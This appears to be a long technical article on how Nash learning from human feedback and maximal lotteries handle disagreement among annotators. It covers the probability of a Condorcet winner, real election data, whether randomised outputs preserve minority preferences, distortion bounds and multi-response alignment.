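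Changing who gives the judgements can have the same effect as errors. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* combines English-speaking users, for whom model 1 is the Condorcet winner, with Spanish-speaking users, whose preferences form a cycle. Model 1 is the overall Condorcet winner only if the English-speaking group has more than half of the weight. A different weighting can change the lottery even when no majority changes direction. The paper also computes lotteries from votes on LMArena, a public site where people compare models' answers. The ordinary lottery selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a robust lottery that protected the worst-off language group gave probability to four models.

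### Why changing the payoff cannot match preferences

Mixing is a weaker goal than preference matching, which requires the output probabilities to equal a target distribution. Shi and colleagues ask whether a better payoff could achieve it without a penalty. They consider targets π* that give all n responses positive probability, and make two assumptions about the payoffs:

- When both players give the same response, the payoff is a constant C that does not depend on the target or on n.
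- When they give different responses i and j, the payoff is f(π*(i)/π*(j)), where f is a smooth function that does not depend on the target or on n.

Developers can learn how people compare two responses, but they do not know how many responses are possible or the sum needed to turn scores into probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual target π* has a ratio π*(i)/π*(j) that equals the odds that someone prefers i to j. The assumptions therefore cover every smooth Ψ applied to the pairwise share.

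By the theorem, no payoff that meets these assumptions makes π* the only solution for every possible target. Part of this follows from the earlier results, because the Bradley–Terry model without ties always has a Condorcet winner, and any payoff that always selects the winner therefore has a solution that always gives one response. The theorem also rules out payoffs that do not always select the winner.

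The proof starts from the fact that if π* is the only solution, it must earn the same against every response j. Otherwise the opponent would avoid some responses, and the remaining equations would be too few to determine all n probabilities. Shi and colleagues then move a little of the target probability from one response to another and compare the payoffs against two further responses. Since the payoffs must stay equal for every target, they conclude that f(x) + xf′(x), the derivative of xf(x), is constant. This gives f(x) = C₂/x + C₃, and the payoff of π* against response j becomes

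C₃ + (C + (n − 1)C₂ − C₃) π*(j).

This is the same for every j, whatever the target, only if C₃ = C + (n − 1)C₂. The constants cannot depend on n, so C₂ must be 0 and C₃ must equal C. Every payoff is then the same, so every strategy is a solution.

The published proof has a gap because it takes a limit as x approaches 0, which misses logarithmic payoffs such as f(x) = log x. This matters because log x is the log-odds payoff, the natural extension of RLHF. The theorem still holds, because a logarithmic term adds a multiple of −log π*(j) to the payoff against j, and no choice of constants can cancel this for every target.

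### Ways round the impossibility

Shi and colleagues point out that matching becomes possible if the payoffs can depend on n, the number of possible responses. In their example, the first player receives −π*(j)/π*(i) for giving response i against a different response j, and n − 1 for giving the same response as the opponent. With two responses split 60/40, the first player receives 1 when the responses are the same, −2/3 for giving response 1 against response 2, and −3/2 for giving response 2 against response 1. Giving response 1 with probability 0.6 earns 0 on average against either response, while any other strategy loses on average against one of them. The method is unworkable for text because the number of possible responses is enormous and unknown, and because it relies on a huge payoff when two players write exactly the same text, which almost never happens.

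Adding a penalty is a more practical way to match preferences, though the theorem does not cover it. Koriyama and Liang show that with the log-odds payoff, Bradley–Terry preferences and τ = 1, the equilibrium gives each response a probability proportional to μ(y)e^(r(y)), where μ is the reference model. If μ is uniform, this is exactly the preference-matching target, so a single τ matches every split between two responses, which was impossible when the payoff was the share itself.

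This does not contradict the theorem, because the matching comes from the penalty. The game has become RLHF with the same penalty, so it shares the weakness that a uniform reference over all possible texts puts most of its probability on nonsense. Without the Bradley–Terry model, it isn't clear what the target should be. Shi and colleagues leave that question open, along with whether a payoff that is continuous but not smooth could succeed without a penalty. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) still cites their theorem as a limit on what game-theoretic training can achieve.

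## How often is there no majority-preferred winner?

Almost every large public election has a Condorcet winner, but such winners become rare when a few people rank a great many responses at random. Liu and colleagues rely on this rarity to argue that Nash learning will usually mix responses. Whether their argument applies to real training depends on how many people judge, how many responses they compare, and how much they agree.

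### Rankings drawn at random

Most of the theory starts from impartial culture, the assumption that each person's ranking is independent and equally likely to be any of the n! rankings of the n responses. Few people defend this as a description of real preferences, but it makes exact calculations possible.

With three judges and three responses, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings. There is no majority-preferred winner when the majorities form a cycle, such as 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. Each of these three majorities needs at least two judges, which takes at least six supporting judgements. A strict ranking can agree with at most two of the majorities, so each judge must agree with exactly two and disagree with a different one. The judges must therefore hold the rankings 123, 231 and 312, in any of six orders. The reverse cycle adds another six combinations,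 so 12 of the 216 have no winner, and a winner exists with probability 17/18.

The table gives the probability of a winner for more responses and more judges:

| Responses | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three judges** | 0.944 | 0.889 | 0.840 | 0.798 | 0.761 | 0.729 |
| **Five judges** | 0.931 | 0.861 | 0.800 | 0.749 | 0.704 | 0.666 |
| **Limit for many judges** | 0.912 | 0.825 | 0.749 | 0.685 | 0.631 | 0.585 |

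With three responses, the probability that a majority-preferred winner exists approaches 3/4 + (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) as the number of judges grows. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari prove in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* that this limit decreases toward zero as responses are added. With 100 responses, the probability is about 0.26 for three judges and 0.09 for very many.

For three responses, Liu and colleagues treated every possible division of a population among the six rankings as equally likely, instead of drawing each person's ranking separately. About 6 per cent of these populations had a cycle, compared with just under 9 per cent in the limit under impartial culture.

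### How fast winners disappear

Researchers calculated the first small cases in 1968 and conjectured that, for a fixed number of judges, the probability of a winner tends to zero as the number of responses grows. Robert May proved this in 1971. He also showed that with three judges the probability is close to 2.78/√n when n is large. The rate for five or more judges remained unknown until Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found it for every odd number. For m judges, the probability is approximately a constant times

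n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up to a whole number.

- With three judges, ⌈m/2⌉ is 2 and the exponent is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2. Halving the chance of a winner takes four times as many responses.
- With five judges, the exponent is 1 − 5/3 = −2/3, and halving the chance takes about 2.8 times as many.
- With any even number of judges, the exponent is −1, so twice as many responses are enough. This case comes from Liu and colleagues.

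A rough count for three judges explains the exponent. For any response y, each judge has a list of responses ranked above it. A response on two of these lists beats y, so y wins only if no two lists overlap. If each list contains a fraction x of the n responses, two lists share about nx² of them. This is less than about one only if x is about 1/√n or smaller. With 10,000 responses, y must be roughly in the top 100 of all three rankings. The chance of this is roughly 1/√n for each judge and n^(−3/2) for all three. Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the chance that one exists is roughly n × n^(−3/2) = n^(−1/2).

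The general case works the same way. Let l = ⌈m/2⌉. A rival that appears on l lists prevents y from winning, and any l lists share about nx^l rivals. For y to win, x must therefore be about n^(−1/l). All m judges rank y that high with probability about n^(−m/l), and multiplying by n gives the formula.

The exponent for even m counts a tie as a failure to win, but a response that ties with some rivals and loses to none can still be an equilibrium by itself. Counting these weak Condorcet winners requires l = m/2 + 1, because a rival then needs a strict majority to rule y out. With four judges, the expected number of weak winners falls as n^(−1/3), so mixing still becomes unavoidable eventually, but much more slowly than the exponent of −1 suggests. With two judges, mixing never becomes unavoidable, because no response can beat one that a judge ranks first.

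### Rankings with favourites

Sauermann's proof relies on all rankings being equally likely. Liu and colleagues extend the rate to the Luce model, which allows some responses to be more popular than others. Each response has a positive weight. A judge picks a response for first place with probability proportional to its weight, then picks second place the same way from the remaining responses, and so on. When all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, as in impartial culture.

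The theorem assumes that every weight lies between two fixed positive numbers. The probability of a winner then falls at the same rate as before, up to powers of log n. Earlier work gave no such rate for rankings that are not uniform.

The proof replaces the step-by-step choice with random waiting times. Each judge draws a waiting time for each response from an exponential distribution whose rate is the response's weight, then ranks the responses from shortest wait to longest. This gives exactly the Luce probabilities. The rivals are also independent of each other once the waiting times for y are known, which helps in counting how many rivals the judges' lists share.

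Liu and colleagues then consider two cases. If the product of the l longest lists' lengths is at least n^(l−1)(log n)², those lists almost certainly share a rival, which prevents y from winning. Otherwise the lists are unusually short, which happens with probability at most about n^(−m/l), up to powers of log n. Summing over all responses gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, they show that if y arrives early enough for every judge, it wins with at least a fixed constant probability. The probability of arriving that early is also of order n^(−m/l), so the exponent cannot be improved.

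The result doesn't require every judge to follow the model. With five judges, the probability of a winner would still tend to zero if one judge ranked the responses in any way, provided that this ranking is independent of the other four.

They also checked the rate by simulation, with 100 to 300 responses for three or four judges and 200 to 400 for five or six. They gave one response a weight between 1 and about 1.65 times that of each other response, then simulated a million panels for each setting and recorded how often this response won. The results closely followed the predicted decline. But even at the highest weight, only 62 per cent of judges on average preferred this response to any given rival, so the simulations do not test what happens when one answer is clearly better.

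### Cycles appear much sooner

The probability that the majorities contain a cycle approaches one much faster than the probability that there is no majority-preferred winner. Liu and colleagues prove that, with at least three judges, the probability of no cycle falls exponentially in n, both under impartial culture and under the Luce model with bounded weights.

With 300 responses, three judges and impartial culture, at least one cycle is almost certain. The responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three, each of which forms a cycle with probability 1/18, independently of the others. The chance that no group forms a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3 per cent, and the chance of no cycles at all is even lower because cycles can also cut across groups. A winner still exists about 15 per cent of the time, because a cycle can involve any three responses, whereas having no winner requires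 every response to lose to or tie with at least one other.

The exponential rate is about whether a reward can represent the majorities, which any cycle rules out, while the slower rate is about whether the equilibrium has to mix. In about 15 per cent of these panels, no reward fits the majorities but the equilibrium is still a single response.

### How many responses are enough?

A limiting rate does not give the probability for a specific number of responses. Liu and colleagues also state an explicit upper bound, but with three judges and equal weights it stays above 1 until there are about 1.6 × 10^30 responses. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound is uninformative for realistic numbers of responses, and we have to rely on exact values and simulation. With three judges and impartial culture, a winner exists about 26 per cent of the time for 100 responses, 8.6 per cent for 1,000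 and 2.8 per cent for 10,000.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 8 × 10^32 strings of seven tokens, so there are more than 10^30 possible texts. But nearly all of them are nonsense, and almost everyone would prefer a sensible answer. The ratio B/A would then have to be enormous, and the bound contains a factor of (2B/A)^(2m). If we count only answers that somebody might reasonably prefer, the weights are closer together but n is far smaller.

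The limit on the weights also stops a favourite from winning. In their introduction, Liu and colleagues suggest that winners become rare even if people select one particular option with high probability. But when the weights are bounded, no option can keep a high probability of being selected as n grows. With n + 1 responses, the probability that a judge ranks a given response first is at most B/(B + nA), which tends to zero.

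A strong favourite can be the Condorcet winner even if few judges rank it first. Suppose one of 10,000 responses has 300 times the weight of each of the others. A judge ranks it first only about 3 per cent of the time, because there are so many others. On average, about 33 responses rank above it, but these usually differ from judge to judge. With three judges, the favourite is therefore the Condorcet winner about three times in four. The theorem still applies if n keeps growing while the ratio stays at 300, but 10,000 responses are far too few for winners to be rare.

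### More responses or more judges?

Liu and colleagues hold the number of judges fixed and let the number of responses grow. The result can be the opposite if the number of responses is fixed and the number of judges grows.

Under the Luce model, the probability that a judge prefers y to y′ is the weight of y divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the probability that y has the shorter waiting time. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same probabilities when its scores are the logarithms of the weights. If one response has a higher weight than every other, more than half of the population prefers it to each rival. As more judges join the panel, their shares approach the population's, and the probability that this response wins approaches one.

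If one of ten responses has weight 2 and the other nine have weight 1, two thirds of the population prefers the favourite to each rival. With three judges, a majority-preferred winner exists about 70 per cent of the time. With 101 judges, the favourite loses to a given rival with probability about 0.00027, so the chance that it loses to any of its nine rivals is at most 0.25 per cent. A winner therefore exists at least 99.7 per cent of the time.

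The number of judges doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of responses. With a million responses, 313 judges would be enough to give the favourite at least a 99 per cent chance of winning if it still had weight 2 and all the others had weight 1. With three judges, the chance that there would be a winner at all is about 0.3 per cent. More judges would be needed if the best few responses had almost equal weights, as they might in a large set of good answers.

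Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari give a general formula for the limit with a fixed number of responses and independent judges. It covers any distribution of rankings:

- If the population has a Condorcet winner, the probability that the panel has one tends to one.
- If every response loses to another in the population, the probability tends to zero.
- Only exact ties in the population can produce a limit between zero and one.

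Under impartial culture, every pair of options is exactly tied in the population, so the bottom row of the earlier table describes an exceptional population, not a typical large one. *An Implication of the k-option Condorcet jury mechanism* (2001), published as an appendix to an article by List and Goodin, makes the same point for three options. With any systematic departure from impartial culture, however slight, the probability of a cycle tends to zero or, less typically, to one as the number of voters grows.

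A slight departure may have little effect unless the panel is very large, because small samples often get a narrow majority wrong. Ties within the panel are a smaller problem. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari show that, for an even number m of judges, the chance of a tie between two given responses is at most about 0.8/√m, or 8 per cent for 100 judges.

### A cycle in the panel and a cycle in the population

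A small panel may have no winner even when the population it comes from has one. Under the Luce model with a single highest weight, the population always has a winner. A panel in that model can therefore lack a winner only because of sampling, and a large enough panel would have one. Under impartial culture, all pairs tie in the population, so it has neither a winner nor a cycle.

A small panel can also pick the wrong winner. In the example with ten responses, the population's favourite wins in only about 22 per cent of three-person panels. In more than two thirds of the panels that have a winner, one of the other nine responses wins. A model trained on such a panel would often give everyone the same answer, and that answer would usually not be the population's favourite.

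A cycle among three judges is weak evidence of a cycle in the population. If the population consists of three equal groups with the rankings 123, 231 and 312, a random panel of three has a cycle with probability 2/9, the chance of drawing one judge from each group. If all six rankings are equally common, the probability is 1/18. Observing a cycle multiplies the odds of the cyclic population relative to the uniform one by only four. A panel of 101 judges would have a cycle at least 99.9 per cent of the time if drawn from the cyclic population, compared with about 9 per cent if drawn from the uniform one.

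Which of these matters depends on whose preferences the model is supposed to follow. If three friends are choosing where to go on holiday, they are the whole group, so a cycle among them is a real disagreement. Annotators, however, usually stand in for a much larger public, and a preference model pools judgements from many people and prompts to try to estimate the share of that public who prefer one response to another. The model's errors can still create or remove a winner, but how often panels of three or five lack a winner does not measure how often the population lacks one. Liu and colleagues note that the case where the numbers of judges and responses both grow remains open.

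### When people disagree about one thing

In 1948, the Scottish economist Duncan Black described a common kind of disagreement that always leaves a winner. Suppose the responses differ only in length, and each person likes a response less the further it is from their ideal length in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. With an odd number of people, the Condorcet winner is the favourite of the person with the median ideal length. The median person and everyone who wants something longer prefer this response to any shorter one, and together they are a majority. The same argument works against any longer response.

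The three-group cycle cannot arise when the three responses lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, because nobody then ranks the middle response last. In the cycle, the groups rank the responses 123, 231 and 312, so each response is some group's last choice and none of them can be the middle one.

A winner is also likely when judges share a standard and differ only through error. The Mallows model represents this standard as a reference ranking and gives each ranking a probability proportional to e^(−ρd), where d is the number of pairs the ranking orders differently from the reference and ρ measures the judges' reliability. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, note that the probability that the reference ranking's top response wins tends to one as the number of voters grows. With only three judges and three responses,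 a cycle occurs about 3.1 per cent of the time if each reversed pair halves a ranking's probability, compared with 5.6 per cent under impartial culture. The Mallows model is more natural than impartial culture for factual questions, where judges try to identify the same correct answer.

### When people disagree about several things

A majority-preferred winner is much less likely to exist when responses vary along more than one dimension. Suppose three people are at the corners of a triangle, the possible responses are all the points in the plane, and each person prefers closer points. Any point not on the line through two of the people can be moved to the nearest point on that line, which brings it closer to both of them. No point lies on all three lines, so for every point, two of the three people prefer some other point.

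Charles Plott showed in 1967 that an unbeaten point in two or more dimensions generally requires a delicate symmetry, with people's ideal points balanced in opposite directions around it. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that without an unbeaten point, a sequence of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, at least when people prefer points closer to their ideal. Answers to an open question can differ in length, tone, caution and political content all at once, and a language model can produce answers between any two others. The many ways answers can vary are a better reason to expect no majority-preferred winner than the assumption that all rankings are equally likely.

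But their results concern a continuous range of options, and a winner is more likely when only a few are available. If people's ideal points are spread symmetrically around a centre, the option closest to the centre beats the others. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann tested twelve models of voting against ranked ballots from three-candidate elections and found that a spatial model fitted best. In that model, the chance of a cycle was about 5 per cent with 100 voters, 0.5 per cent with 1,000 and 0.06 per cent with 10,000.

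Some populations produce a winner even less often than impartial culture does. Sauermann proves that the lowest possible probability for n responses comes from a population divided equally among n rankings, each made by moving the first response of the previous ranking to the end. With three judges, a winner then exists with probability (3n − 2)/n². This is 7/9 for three responses and about 3 per cent for 100 responses, where impartial culture gives 26 per cent. As the number of judges grows, the probability falls exponentially towards zero, because the population's majority preferences form a cycle.

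This disproves a claim by William Gehrlein, who wrote the standard book on the subject, that impartial culture is the worst case. Sauermann reports that Tsetlin and colleagues proved a narrower version of the claim, that with three candidates impartial culture minimises the probability of a majority-preferred winner if the population's own majorities are free of cycles.

### Elections and polls

The best evidence on how often winners are missing comes from ranked ballots, which reveal every pairwise majority at once. *BallotRank* (2026) provides figures for two sets of public elections and for polls on the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where groups rank options of any kind:

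| Data | Contests | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | About 5,880 (26.4%) |

The internet polls are closer to a panel of annotators, because many have few voters. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, earlier analysed 10,354 non-political polls and found cycles in 17 per cent of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100, and 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300. We would expect this pattern if many of the cycles in small polls came from sampling, although large and small polls may also differ in their subjects and number of options.

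Other elections and surveys also suggest that cycles are rare when there are many voters. Tideman and Plassmann extracted 883 three-candidate contests, each with 350 to 1,957 voters, from 84 ranked-ballot elections of the Electoral Reform Society. Of these contests, 0.7 per cent had a cycle. The figure was 0.4 per cent in three-way contests constructed from American survey respondents' ratings of politicians, with 759 to 2,521 respondents each.

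A 2014 review of 37 studies by Adrian Van Deemen found a higher rate, with Condorcet's paradox occurring in 25 of 265 elections of all sizes, or 9.4 per cent. The figure may be too high, since researchers are more likely to write about an election with a paradox than one without.

The few cycles in large elections tend to be narrow. In the 2022 election for a school director in Oakland, California, Hutchinson beat Resnick, Resnick beat Manigo and Manigo beat Hutchinson. Manigo's majority over Hutchinson was 11,370 to 11,322, so if 25 of Manigo's supporters had switched to Hutchinson, Hutchinson would have been the majority-preferred winner. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) identifies only one earlier cycle among hundreds of American ranked-choice elections, in a 2021 Minneapolis council race. It also notes that the Minneapolis cycle might have disappeared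 if voters had been able to rank all five candidates.

Ties account for many of the missing winners in some data. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a varied collection that includes votes, sports results and rankings of cities. Of these elections, 86 per cent have a strict Condorcet winner and another 8 per cent have only a weak one, which ties with at least one option but loses to none. In the remaining 6 per cent, every option loses to another, so the equilibrium of the majority game must be mixed. For city rankings, the corresponding figures are 37, 28 and 35 per cent. If every election without a strict winner were counted as requiring mixing, the overall rate would more than double, from 6 to 14 per cent.

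### Judgements of language-model outputs

Elections are an imperfect guide to language models because they have many voters and few candidates, while training data are more likely to have few judges and many possible responses. The comparisons that developers already collect are more relevant, but most of them cannot show whether a majority-preferred winner is missing. If annotators see only two responses to a prompt, one wins or they tie, so no cycle is possible. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators typically rank only a few responses.

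Human votes on LMArena provide some indirect evidence. The ordinary maximal lottery mentioned earlier selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no other model in the comparison beat it. But that lottery was over whole models, compared across many prompts. One model can beat all the others on average even if many individual prompts have no winning response, and the reverse is also possible.

Developers often use a language model in place of human annotators. A single model may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because nothing forces its separate judgements to fit one ranking. Such a cycle shows that the model is inconsistent, not that people disagree, but a system trained on those judgements might still end up mixing its answers.

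To measure directly how often there is no majority-preferred winner, researchers would need people to compare every pair in a large set of responses to the same prompt. Ten responses make 45 pairs. Estimating the share of people who prefer one response to the other, with a standard error of five percentage points, takes about 100 judgements per pair, or 4,500 per prompt. Even then, a majority of 52 to 48 would be hard to distinguish from a tie.

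## Does randomising preserve minority preferences?

A model that randomises can give different responses to the same prompt, but none of them has to be one that a minority prefers. Liu and colleagues treat variety and minority protection as the same thing when they ask whether a trained model will diversify its outputs "or, put differently, preserve minority preferences".

Their argument about variety is sound under its own assumptions. When there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, Nash learning does not settle on a single response, and such winners are rare in their random model when a few judges rank many responses. In their discussion, however, they concede that equilibria "may overlook certain preferences" and call for better methods. Their evidence for this concession is the four-way cycle described earlier, in which one response gets no probability.

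Preserving minority preferences could mean at least four things:

- Variety: the model gives more than one response to the prompt.
- Inclusion: the favourite response of every sizeable group has some chance of appearing.
- Proportionality: the probabilities match the division of opinion, so a view that 30 per cent of people hold appears about 30 per cent of the time.
- Coverage: when the model offers several responses at once, nearly everyone finds one they like at least as much as any alternative.

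The theorem establishes variety, and only when there is no winner.

### A minority that gets nothing

With two responses and no tie, one beats the other, so the only equilibrium is to give the winning response every time. Reward maximisation has the same result. If 51 per cent of people prefer response 1 and 49 per cent prefer response 2, the 49 per cent never see the response they prefer unless a penalty holds the model near its starting point.

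A minority can also get nothing when there is no winner. Suppose that 99 people rank four responses:

| Ranking | People | Ranking | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 20 | DABC | 13 |
| BCAD | 20 | DBCA | 13 |
| CABD | 20 | DCAB | 13 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 66 to 33. All three beat D by 60 to 39. No response is a Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium lottery picks A, B and C with probability 1/3 each and never picks D. Yet 39 people rank D first, nearly twice as many as rank any other response first.

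Suppose the prompt asks whether a town should build on its park. A, B and C are three ways of saying no, and D says yes. The model would vary its wording from one conversation to the next but would never say yes, although 39 per cent of people want that answer. If the developer had included only one of A, B and C, that answer would have been the Condorcet winner. Including all three leaves no Condorcet winner and produces a mixture, but D's probability is zero either way.

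Suppose there are two opinions, each with any number of wordings, and each person ranks every wording of their own opinion above every wording of the other. Each wording of the majority opinion then beats each wording of the minority opinion, so the Smith set contains only wordings of the majority opinion. An equilibrium strategy never gives a response outside the Smith set, so it never gives a wording of the minority opinion, even if almost half the population holds that opinion.

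Even if mixing is likely because there are so many possible responses, it may not preserve minority preferences. Suppose that two of three judges hold one opinion and the third holds another, and that each judge ranks the wordings within each opinion at random. As the number of wordings grows, the probability of a Condorcet winner tends to zero, so the equilibrium almost always mixes, but only among wordings of the majority opinion.

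A developer could group the wordings by opinion and treat each opinion as one option. The mixture would then be over opinions, but there would be far fewer options, and Condorcet winners are common when there are few options.

Very small differences in wording can also create a mixture. Suppose one answer beats every other, and someone adds two rewordings of it that everyone ranks next to the original. If the three versions form a cycle with majorities of 50.1 per cent, the lottery changes from always choosing the original to choosing each version a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-duplicate can change a maximal lottery however close the copy is to the original. The number of distinct responses would increase here, although nobody's view of the substance has changed.

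### Probabilities that do not match the groups

In the three-group cycle, the lottery includes every group's favourite and matches the sizes of the groups, but only because the groups are equal. The match disappears when their sizes change:

| Ranking | Share of people | Probability of their favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 123 | 49% | 50% |
| 231 | 26% | 2% |
| 312 | 25% | 48% |

The second and third groups are almost the same size, but one group's favourite appears 2 per cent of the time and the other's appears 48 per cent of the time. Response 2 does badly because it loses heavily to response 1, while response 3 beats response 1 by 51 to 49. If another 2 per cent of people joined the first group, response 1 would become the Condorcet winner and be chosen every time.

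Lower-ranked choices also matter. People in the 26 per cent group rank response 3 second, so they get one of their top two choices half the time, while the largest group gets its last choice 48 per cent of the time. The lottery does not favour large groups in any simple way, but its probabilities don't measure how many people hold each view. Changing the payoff cannot fix this in general, because of the impossibility result from Shi and colleagues discussed earlier.

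Random dictatorship, which picks the favourite of a randomly chosen person, does match first choices. For the 99 people, it picks D with probability 39/99 and each of the other three with probability 20/99. If A, B and C express the same opinion, that opinion is picked with probability 60/99 and D's with probability 39/99, matching the shares of people who hold them.

This has a cost in the majority game. Random dictatorship earns only about 0.46 against the equilibrium lottery, because it often gives D, which most people rank last. It also needs information that the game does not use. Here is a second population of 99 people with exactly the same majorities:

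| Ranking | People | Ranking | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABDC | 27 | ADBC | 6 |
| BCDA | 27 | BDCA | 6 |
| CADB | 27 | CDAB | 6 |

A still beats B by 66 to 33, and so on around the cycle, and D still loses to each of the others by 60 to 39. But nobody in this population ranks D first. Nash learning and standard reward fitting use only the pairwise shares, so neither could choose D 39 per cent of the time in one population and never in the other. Inclusion and proportionality therefore require different data as well as a different objective.

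### What can be said for the lottery

Giving a single response also disadvantages minorities. When there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, every fixed answer has an alternative that a majority would prefer, and a widely used model would repeat its fixed answer in every conversation. The lottery avoids entrenching one group's choice.

The same defence applies to the 99 people if A, B and C are three different policies, not three wordings of one. Each is the favourite of 20 people, who get it a third of the time under the lottery. Leaving out D may also be reasonable, because 60 people rank it last and random dictatorship would choose it 39 per cent of the time. Whether to include D depends on what the user wants. Someone asking what people think about the park should hear about the 39 people who favour D, while a group that wants one recommendation has a reason to avoid the option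 that most of its members rank last.

A more formal defence concerns average welfare. The comparisons record which response people prefer but not how much they prefer it. Suppose person i gets a value r_i(y) between 0 and 1 from response y. The welfare of a model is the average value people get from its responses. Many sets of values could have produced the same comparisons, so a developer cannot be sure which response gives people the highest average value.

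Distortion measures how costly this uncertainty can be. For a given table of pairwise shares, it is

the largest possible value of (best achievable welfare) / (the model's welfare),

where the maximum is over all sets of values that could have produced the table. A distortion of 1 means that the model is always optimal, and a distortion of 10 means that another model could achieve ten times its welfare. The metric distortion discussed earlier applies the same idea to distances between people and responses.

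Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang compared Nash learning and RLHF by this standard. As Halpern and colleagues report, they assumed that each person's judgements follow a Bradley–Terry model, so that person i prefers y to y′ with probability

1/(1 + e^−η(r_i(y) − r_i(y′))).

The number η measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. For large η, the worst-case distortions are:

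| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| RLHF without a penalty | At least about η, and at most a constant times η² |
| Nash learning | At most about η/2 |
| Any method that sees one comparison per person | At least about η/2 |

Nash learning therefore has the best possible guarantee for this kind of data, apart from terms that become negligible as η grows. RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad. Halpern and colleagues add that Nash learning keeps its optimal guarantee with a KL penalty, as long as it is compared with models that stay equally close to the reference model.

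### Why high average welfare can leave a minority out

Average welfare does not depend on how evenly people share the benefits. Suppose 60 per cent of people get a value of 1 from response 1 and 0 from response 2, and the other 40 per cent get the reverse. A model that always gives response 1 achieves the highest possible average, 0.6, but gives 40 per cent of people nothing. A model that gives each response in proportion to its support achieves a lower average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

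Nash learning can come close to its worst-case distortion by ignoring a minority with strong preferences. Take η = 20 and two responses:

| Group | Value of response 1 | Value of response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 19% of people | 1 | 0 |
| 81% of people | 0 | 0.025 |

People in the small group almost always choose response 1. People in the large group barely care, so they choose response 2 only about 62 per cent of the time. Overall, response 2 wins by about 50.4 to 49.6 per cent, so Nash learning always gives response 2. Average welfare is then about 0.02, while response 1 would give 0.19, more than nine times as much. That ratio is close to η/2, which is 10.

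No method could detect the problem from these comparisons alone, because a population split almost evenly between two groups with equally strong preferences would produce the same shares. The guarantee is an advantage over RLHF, but it means only that no method with the same information has a much better worst case, and it doesn't ensure a minimum for any group.

A developer who cares about equality could use a different measure, such as Nash welfare, which multiplies the value each person gets from a response instead of averaging it. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both have the same average, but the equal response has the higher product. They also describe results showing that one comparison per person is not enough to tell which of two responses scores higher on such a measure, because an indifferent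 population and one with two opposed camps can both split evenly.

### Offering several responses

Minorities may do better if people can choose from several responses. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a model that produces k responses to a prompt, from which the user picks a favourite. The model wins against another model that gives one response if a randomly chosen user likes at least one of the k responses at least as much as the other model's response. It achieves (k, f(k))-robust alignment if it wins with probability at least f(k) against any such model. A family of models achieves asymptotic universal alignment if f(k) approaches 1 as k grows.

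This standard limits how often a model can leave out the favourite response of a large enough minority. Suppose a share g of the population ranks a response first, and a set of k responses omits it with probability u. A rival that always gives this response wins with probability at least gu, so gu can be at most 1 − f(k). If nine responses achieve a win rate of 90 per cent, a response that 30 per cent of people rank first can be missing from at most a third of the sets, but one that 8 per cent rank first could be missing from all of them.

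When the model offers k responses, the best guarantee that holds for every population is f(k) = k/(k + 1), which is 1/2 for one response, 2/3 for two and 9/10 for nine. To see why it cannot be higher, suppose that all rankings of n responses are equally common and a rival picks a response at random. If the model's k responses are distinct and the rival's is not among them, each of the k + 1 is equally likely to be a person's favourite, so the rival wins with probability 1/(k + 1). The rival sometimes picks a response the model already offers, which raises the model's win rate slightly, to k/(k + 1) × (1 + 1/n).

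Cai and Zheng prove that drawing k responses from a model trained by Nash learning can fail to improve on a win rate of about 1/2, however large k is. In the 51/49 split, for example, the equilibrium always gives response 1, so a hundred draws produce a hundred copies of it, and 49 per cent of people still prefer a rival that gives response 2.

They attribute the failure to a lack of diversity and illustrate this with a Condorcet winner. But a mixed equilibrium can fail in much the same way. In the example with 99 people, repeated draws from the lottery soon produce A, B and C, which satisfies the 60 people who rank D last. The other 39 still prefer D to all three, so the win rate against D never rises above 60/99, or about 61 per cent.

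### A game with more than two players

To achieve the best rate, Cai and Zheng replace the majority game with a game for k + 1 players. Each player gives one response and earns the share of people who prefer it to all k other responses. In a symmetric equilibrium, all players draw their responses independently from the same strategy π, so each wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1). No player can do better by switching, so no rival response beats k draws from π with probability greater than 1/(k + 1). The k draws therefore win at least k/(k + 1) of the time.

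A player in this game gains little from giving a response that the others already give. Consider the 51/49 split with three players, so that k = 2. Let x be the probability that each player gives response 1. A player who gives response 1 earns 0.51(1 − x)² on average, because they score only if the other two players both give response 2. A player who gives response 2 earns 0.49x². These amounts are equal when x is about 0.505. Two draws from this strategy have a win rate of at least 87.5 per cent against any single response, compared with 51 per cent for two draws from the Nash learning model.

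For the 99 people, the three-player game has a symmetric equilibrium that selects each of the four responses about a quarter of the time. Two draws from this equilibrium include D about 44 per cent of the time, whereas the ordinary lottery never selects D.

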